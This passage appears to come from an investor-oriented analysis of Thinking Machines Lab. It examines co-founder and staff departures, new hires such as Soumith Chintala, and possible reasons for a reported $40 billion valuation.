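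Kahn and Goldman suggest that new laboratories lose staff partly because Meta, Google and OpenAI can pay far more in cash, and because shares in Google or Meta are easy to sell. Young laboratories may also struggle to get enough processors for their research. A former OpenAI researcher in contact with some Thinking Machines Lab employees said they had been frustrated by an unclear product direction, but that the company had since dealt with the problem. The researcher thought most of the January departures had more to do with money.

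### Did a third of the team leave?

The search-engine description of Стаценко's Russian article about the November funding report includes the claim that a third of the team has left, and adds that some of the former staff moved to Meta. The line under the article's headline mentions only founders who went to competitors. The share who left is different depending on whether "team" means the co-founders, the original staff or all employees.

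For the co-founders the claim is wrong. Four of the six have left, which is two-thirds, and only Murati and Schulman remain.

The one-third figure is probably wrong for the whole staff too. The company had about 30 researchers when it launched in February 2025. By mid-April 2026 it had roughly 130 employees, according to Shopifreaks' *Meta has now poached five founding members from Mira Murati's Thinking Machines* (2026), and about a week later TechCrunch put the number at around 140. If those 140 were the two-thirds who stayed, about 70 people had left. Press reports account for about 14 departures, or 9% of everyone who had worked there. Reporters do not hear about every resignation, but they have watched this company closely and are unlikely to have missed more than 50.

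The claim that a third left is roughly right for the founding team, but would greatly exaggerate the loss if applied to the whole company. By 21 April 2026, The Next Web had counted nine departures from the original staff of 30, or 30%, with five people going to Meta, three to OpenAI and one to xAI. A few days later, daily.dev, summarising TechCrunch's reporting, put the number of founding members lost to Meta at seven, which would raise the total to 11, or 37%. Weng's exit in July would make it 12, or 40%. The Next Web also wrote that the company had lost the majority of the team it was built around, but nine departures would be a majority only if that team had fewer than 18 members.

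### Who stayed and who joined

John Schulman, the chief scientist, is the most important of those who stayed. Murati has relied on him for research since the launch, and his work at OpenAI was one of the main attractions for the seed investors.

Murati replaced Zoph as chief technology officer with Soumith Chintala, who had come from Meta and co-created PyTorch, the free software most researchers use to write and train AI models. The Next Web says the company brought him in after Zoph left, but Outlook Business' *Mira Murati’s Thinking Machines Lab Takes Talent Hit* reported his appointment together with the departures, so Murati had presumably already chosen him. His experience suits a company that sells training software. Zoph's speciality was post-training, which is closer to making a good chatbot.

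Others followed from Meta, including Piotr Dollár, who co-authored Segment Anything, a well-known model for picking out objects in pictures. TechCrunch's *Meta’s loss is Thinking Machines’ gain* names several more recruits. Neal Wu had won three gold medals at the International Olympiad in Informatics and been a founding member of the programming startup Cognition. Liliang Ren had spent two and a half years at Microsoft training models for code, and Erik Wijmans came from Apple.

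These are strong hires, but they don't show that the new team is as good as the old one. Reporters list the recruits with the most impressive records, so readers learn little about the other hundred. There is also no public measure of how well the researchers work together, which matters a good deal when dozens of them share one expensive training run.

Turnover is also high at companies whose valuations have risen sharply. The Next Web, citing Fortune, wrote that OpenAI retains 67% of its researchers and Google DeepMind 78%, but did not say over what period. Losing most of the co-founders within two years is more unusual.

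### Why departures matter more in a young AI company

Thinking Machines Lab had almost nothing except its people when it sold shares in July 2025, so every departure removed part of what the investors had paid for. Fortune (2025) noted during the seed talks that investors were especially eager for AI startups with "a certain pedigree". The $10 billion pre-money valuation came to about $330 million for each of the roughly 30 researchers at launch.

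Researchers also know things that their employer can't easily write down. Training a large model involves hundreds of choices about data, software and settings, and knowing what failed is often as useful as knowing what succeeded. Someone who leaves for a rival can't lawfully take the code, but will remember which ideas didn't work. In California, where the company is based, courts will not enforce most agreements that forbid staff to join a competitor. Google DeepMind has used such agreements in Britain, where it has many researchers, to stop people from joining rivals for six to 12 months while paying their full salary.

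One departure can also lead to others. Metz and Schoenholz were to report to Zoph at OpenAI, so hiring Zoph, a respected leader, may have helped OpenAI recruit his two colleagues. The employees who stay then wonder whether those who left know something they don't.

Investors wonder what a co-founder's resignation means, because co-founders see the accounts and the unfinished models before they do. But a resignation is a weaker signal when another company is offering the co-founder a very large sum. Suppose a co-founder holds 2% of a $12 billion company and has earned a quarter of those shares. Leaving means giving up the rest, worth $180 million on paper. Even someone who thought the valuation was fair would gain by taking a firm cash offer above that amount, and a cautious person might accept much less.

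### What an investor can check

To judge whether the departures have damaged the company, investors can start by looking at who built its current products. Inkling came out in July 2026, six months after Zoph and Metz left and a few days before Weng did. Large models take many months to prepare, so it may include some of their work. Inkling 2 Small is better evidence about the present staff, because the company released it more than three months after the last of the four co-founders left. Investors under a confidentiality agreement can also ask to see the software's change history, which records who wrote what, and check how many of those people still work there.

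Joshua Gross may be a more worrying loss than some of the co-founders. He built Tinker, the service that brings in the company's revenue, and now leads engineering teams at Meta. The company has kept adding models to Tinker since he left in March 2026, which suggests that other engineers can run and extend it. An investor would want to know how often Tinker has failed since then and how long repairs took.

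Shares are the main incentive for the remaining staff to stay. Startup employees usually earn their shares over four years, a process called vesting, and get none if they leave in the first year. On that schedule, someone who joined at the launch in February 2025 would have earned 44% of their shares by November 2026 and would lose the rest by leaving. Founders often get better terms, but the terms for Thinking Machines Lab's founders are not public. A new lead investor can ask Schulman and other key people to accept a longer vesting schedule as a condition of the deal.

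The company can reuse any shares that the departing founders gave up. If two co-founders had each forfeited 1%, the company could offer new recruits 2%, worth $800 million at the proposed valuation, without reducing anyone else's stake. That would help explain how a startup could compete with Meta for recruits, though it would not replace the people who left.

Hiring records are also useful, especially how many candidates accept an offer and whether the company loses candidates to the same two or three rivals. An investor can call former employees, who sometimes speak more freely than current ones, although those now working for a competitor have reasons to speak badly of the company.

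### What could have raised the price

Neither Accel nor Thinking Machines Lab has publicly explained the $40 billion valuation. Among investors, Nvidia has come closest to giving a reason, by presenting its involvement as support for American developers of open-source AI. That might explain why Nvidia would invest, but not why it would pay this price. Most other explanations are inferences by reporters and analysts. A good explanation should account for the rise since July 2025 and for why talks at about $40 billion have apparently gone further than the talks at $50 billion did.

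The company had no product at the seed round. It has since opened Tinker to everyone, released the Inkling models and shown "interaction models", an AI system for working alongside people. *Mira Murati resurfaces with AI governance warning, new product* (Dina, 2026) described the system in June. With a working product, investors no longer face the large risk that the company will never make anything. The Next Web considers this part of why the departures alone give an incomplete picture of the company.

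But the products don't obviously justify such a high price. The company conceded that Inkling was not the best model available, and the much stronger Inkling 2 Small arrived too late to explain the price, since The Information had reported a valuation of at least $40 billion two months earlier. Accel may have seen early versions, but it does not seem to have paid extra for them, because the November valuation was no higher.

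Park argues more specifically that investors pay a premium because Thinking Machines Lab is the only American laboratory whose open-weight models compete with the best Chinese ones. That may matter to some customers, but "compete" overstates the position of the models on sale in September, which were well behind Moonshot's. The article is also unreliable on details. It says that Tinker launched alongside Inkling-Small, but Tinker was already nine months old by then.

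Revenue had changed more clearly since the company's two earlier attempts to raise money. It had none in July 2025 and had barely begun to charge customers in November 2025. By September 2026 its annualised revenue was reportedly in the hundreds of millions of dollars. An investor who rejected a $50 billion valuation in 2025 because nobody knew whether customers would pay could reasonably reconsider.

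Revenue still directly accounts for only a small part of the valuation. At Modal's multiple, $300 million in revenue would support a valuation of less than $5 billion, so the rest must come from expected growth, the team and technology, or optimism.

Investors have been paying more for AI companies in general, so a typical startup might have tripled in price without doing anything unusual. Stanciuc reported that Modal's price rose 3.4 times in five months. The same rise would take the seed round's $12 billion to about $41 billion. But Modal's usage tripled over the same period, so its price relative to usage rose by only about 13%, and most of the increase could reflect a bigger business. Laboratories with no revenue are a better test of whether investors have become willing to pay more, and there too investors have agreed to price rises of several times within a year.

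The timing counts against this explanation. If the whole market rose between November 2025 and September 2026, Thinking Machines Lab should have found it easier to get $50 billion the second time, but it discussed a lower price. Dina's report on Cognition suggests that investors had not become cautious about every AI company. So either the original request was far too high, or something about Thinking Machines Lab held its price down while others rose.

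Nvidia may recover some of its money through chip sales, so its participation could support a higher valuation. The Next Web treats those sales as Nvidia's real motive, which is plausible, though Nvidia has not said so. But Accel is reportedly leading the negotiation over price, and the valuation was the same in November, when accounts of the new report did not mention Nvidia as a buyer.

Nvidia may also have helped indirectly. Kahn and Goldman cite a shortage of processors as one reason researchers leave new laboratories. Thinking Machines Lab agreed its large hardware deal with Nvidia in March 2026, and by late April it had also signed a multibillion-dollar contract with Google for cloud access to Nvidia's GB300 chips, according to daily.dev. By May, a researcher who had worried in January about running out of computing power had less reason to leave, and investors had less reason to worry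 about researchers leaving.

One possible explanation is that the company rebuilt its team. The strongest evidence is that it released its models after most of the departures, and that the newer ones improved quickly. Investors may also value the larger staff. The $40 billion valuation comes to roughly $290 million for each of about 140 employees, a little less than the $330 million per researcher at the time of the seed round. Investors therefore do not seem to be paying more per person than before, although the comparison is crude because the 140 figure includes people who are not researchers and dates from April.

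The recruits do not prove that the company was worth more. TechCrunch suggested that some joined because shares priced at a $12 billion valuation had room to rise. If so, the prospect of a higher price helped rebuild the team, which then made a higher price easier to justify. This loop can continue for years, but a failed funding round can reverse it.

Revenue is probably the main reason the price rose, because it changed most between the failed talks and the present ones. High prices for other companies explain why investors would value that revenue so generously. The evidence that Nvidia affected the price is weaker, and products and staff matter mostly because the revenue depends on them. These are inferences from the timing and the public figures, and Accel's partners may have had quite different reasons.

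### Did the price rise despite the departures?

The departures may well have lowered the price while something else raised it by more, as the claim that it rose "despite" them implies. The usual evidence is that $40 billion is more than three times the seed valuation but at least 20% below the $50 billion that the company wanted in 2025. On a simple reading, the departures account for that $10 billion difference.

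That reading treats an asking price as a market price, but no investor is known to have agreed to $50 billion. If a homeowner asks $500,000, finds no buyer, discovers a leaking roof and accepts $400,000 a year later, the leak did not necessarily lower the price by $100,000, because perhaps nobody would have paid more than $350,000 in the first place. The public evidence does not show whether Thinking Machines Lab's price has risen or fallen since November 2025. It has risen by a third if the best offer the company could have had then was $30 billion, but fallen by about 11% if that offer was $45 billion.

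The 20% gap is also uncertain because the $50 billion may not have been a pre-money figure. If it included $5 billion of new money, the pre-money request was $45 billion, and the company is now discussing 11% less.

Tulloch had already left when the company asked for $50 billion, so investors could see any damage from his exit from the start. Zoph and Metz left about two months into the talks. OpenAI had by then been working on the hires for several weeks, and the former OpenAI researcher who spoke to Kahn and Goldman suggested that Simo saw a chance to disrupt the fundraising. If so, the talks contributed to the departures. Slow progress in the talks could have had the same effect without any plan by OpenAI, since staff who doubt that their shares will rise are more likely to accept cash.

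Some departures may not have hurt the price. Reports of an unclear product direction might suggest that Zoph and Murati disagreed about what the company should build, though there is no direct evidence of this. If they did disagree, Zoph's exit could have made decisions easier.

Even so, the departures probably lowered the price. Kahn and Goldman note that venture capital firms generally dislike founders leaving, and The Next Web lists the exits among the reasons the earlier round failed. An investor who learns that most of the founders have left will at least use that to bargain. Multiplying the seed valuation by the increases at other AI companies suggests the company would have been worth between $18 billion and $60 billion if the founders had stayed, which is too wide a range to show how much their leaving lowered the price.

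Private offers might provide better evidence. If an investor made a written offer before 14 January 2026 and then withdrew or reduced it after Zoph left, the difference would give an estimate of how much his departure lowered the price. No such offer has become public.
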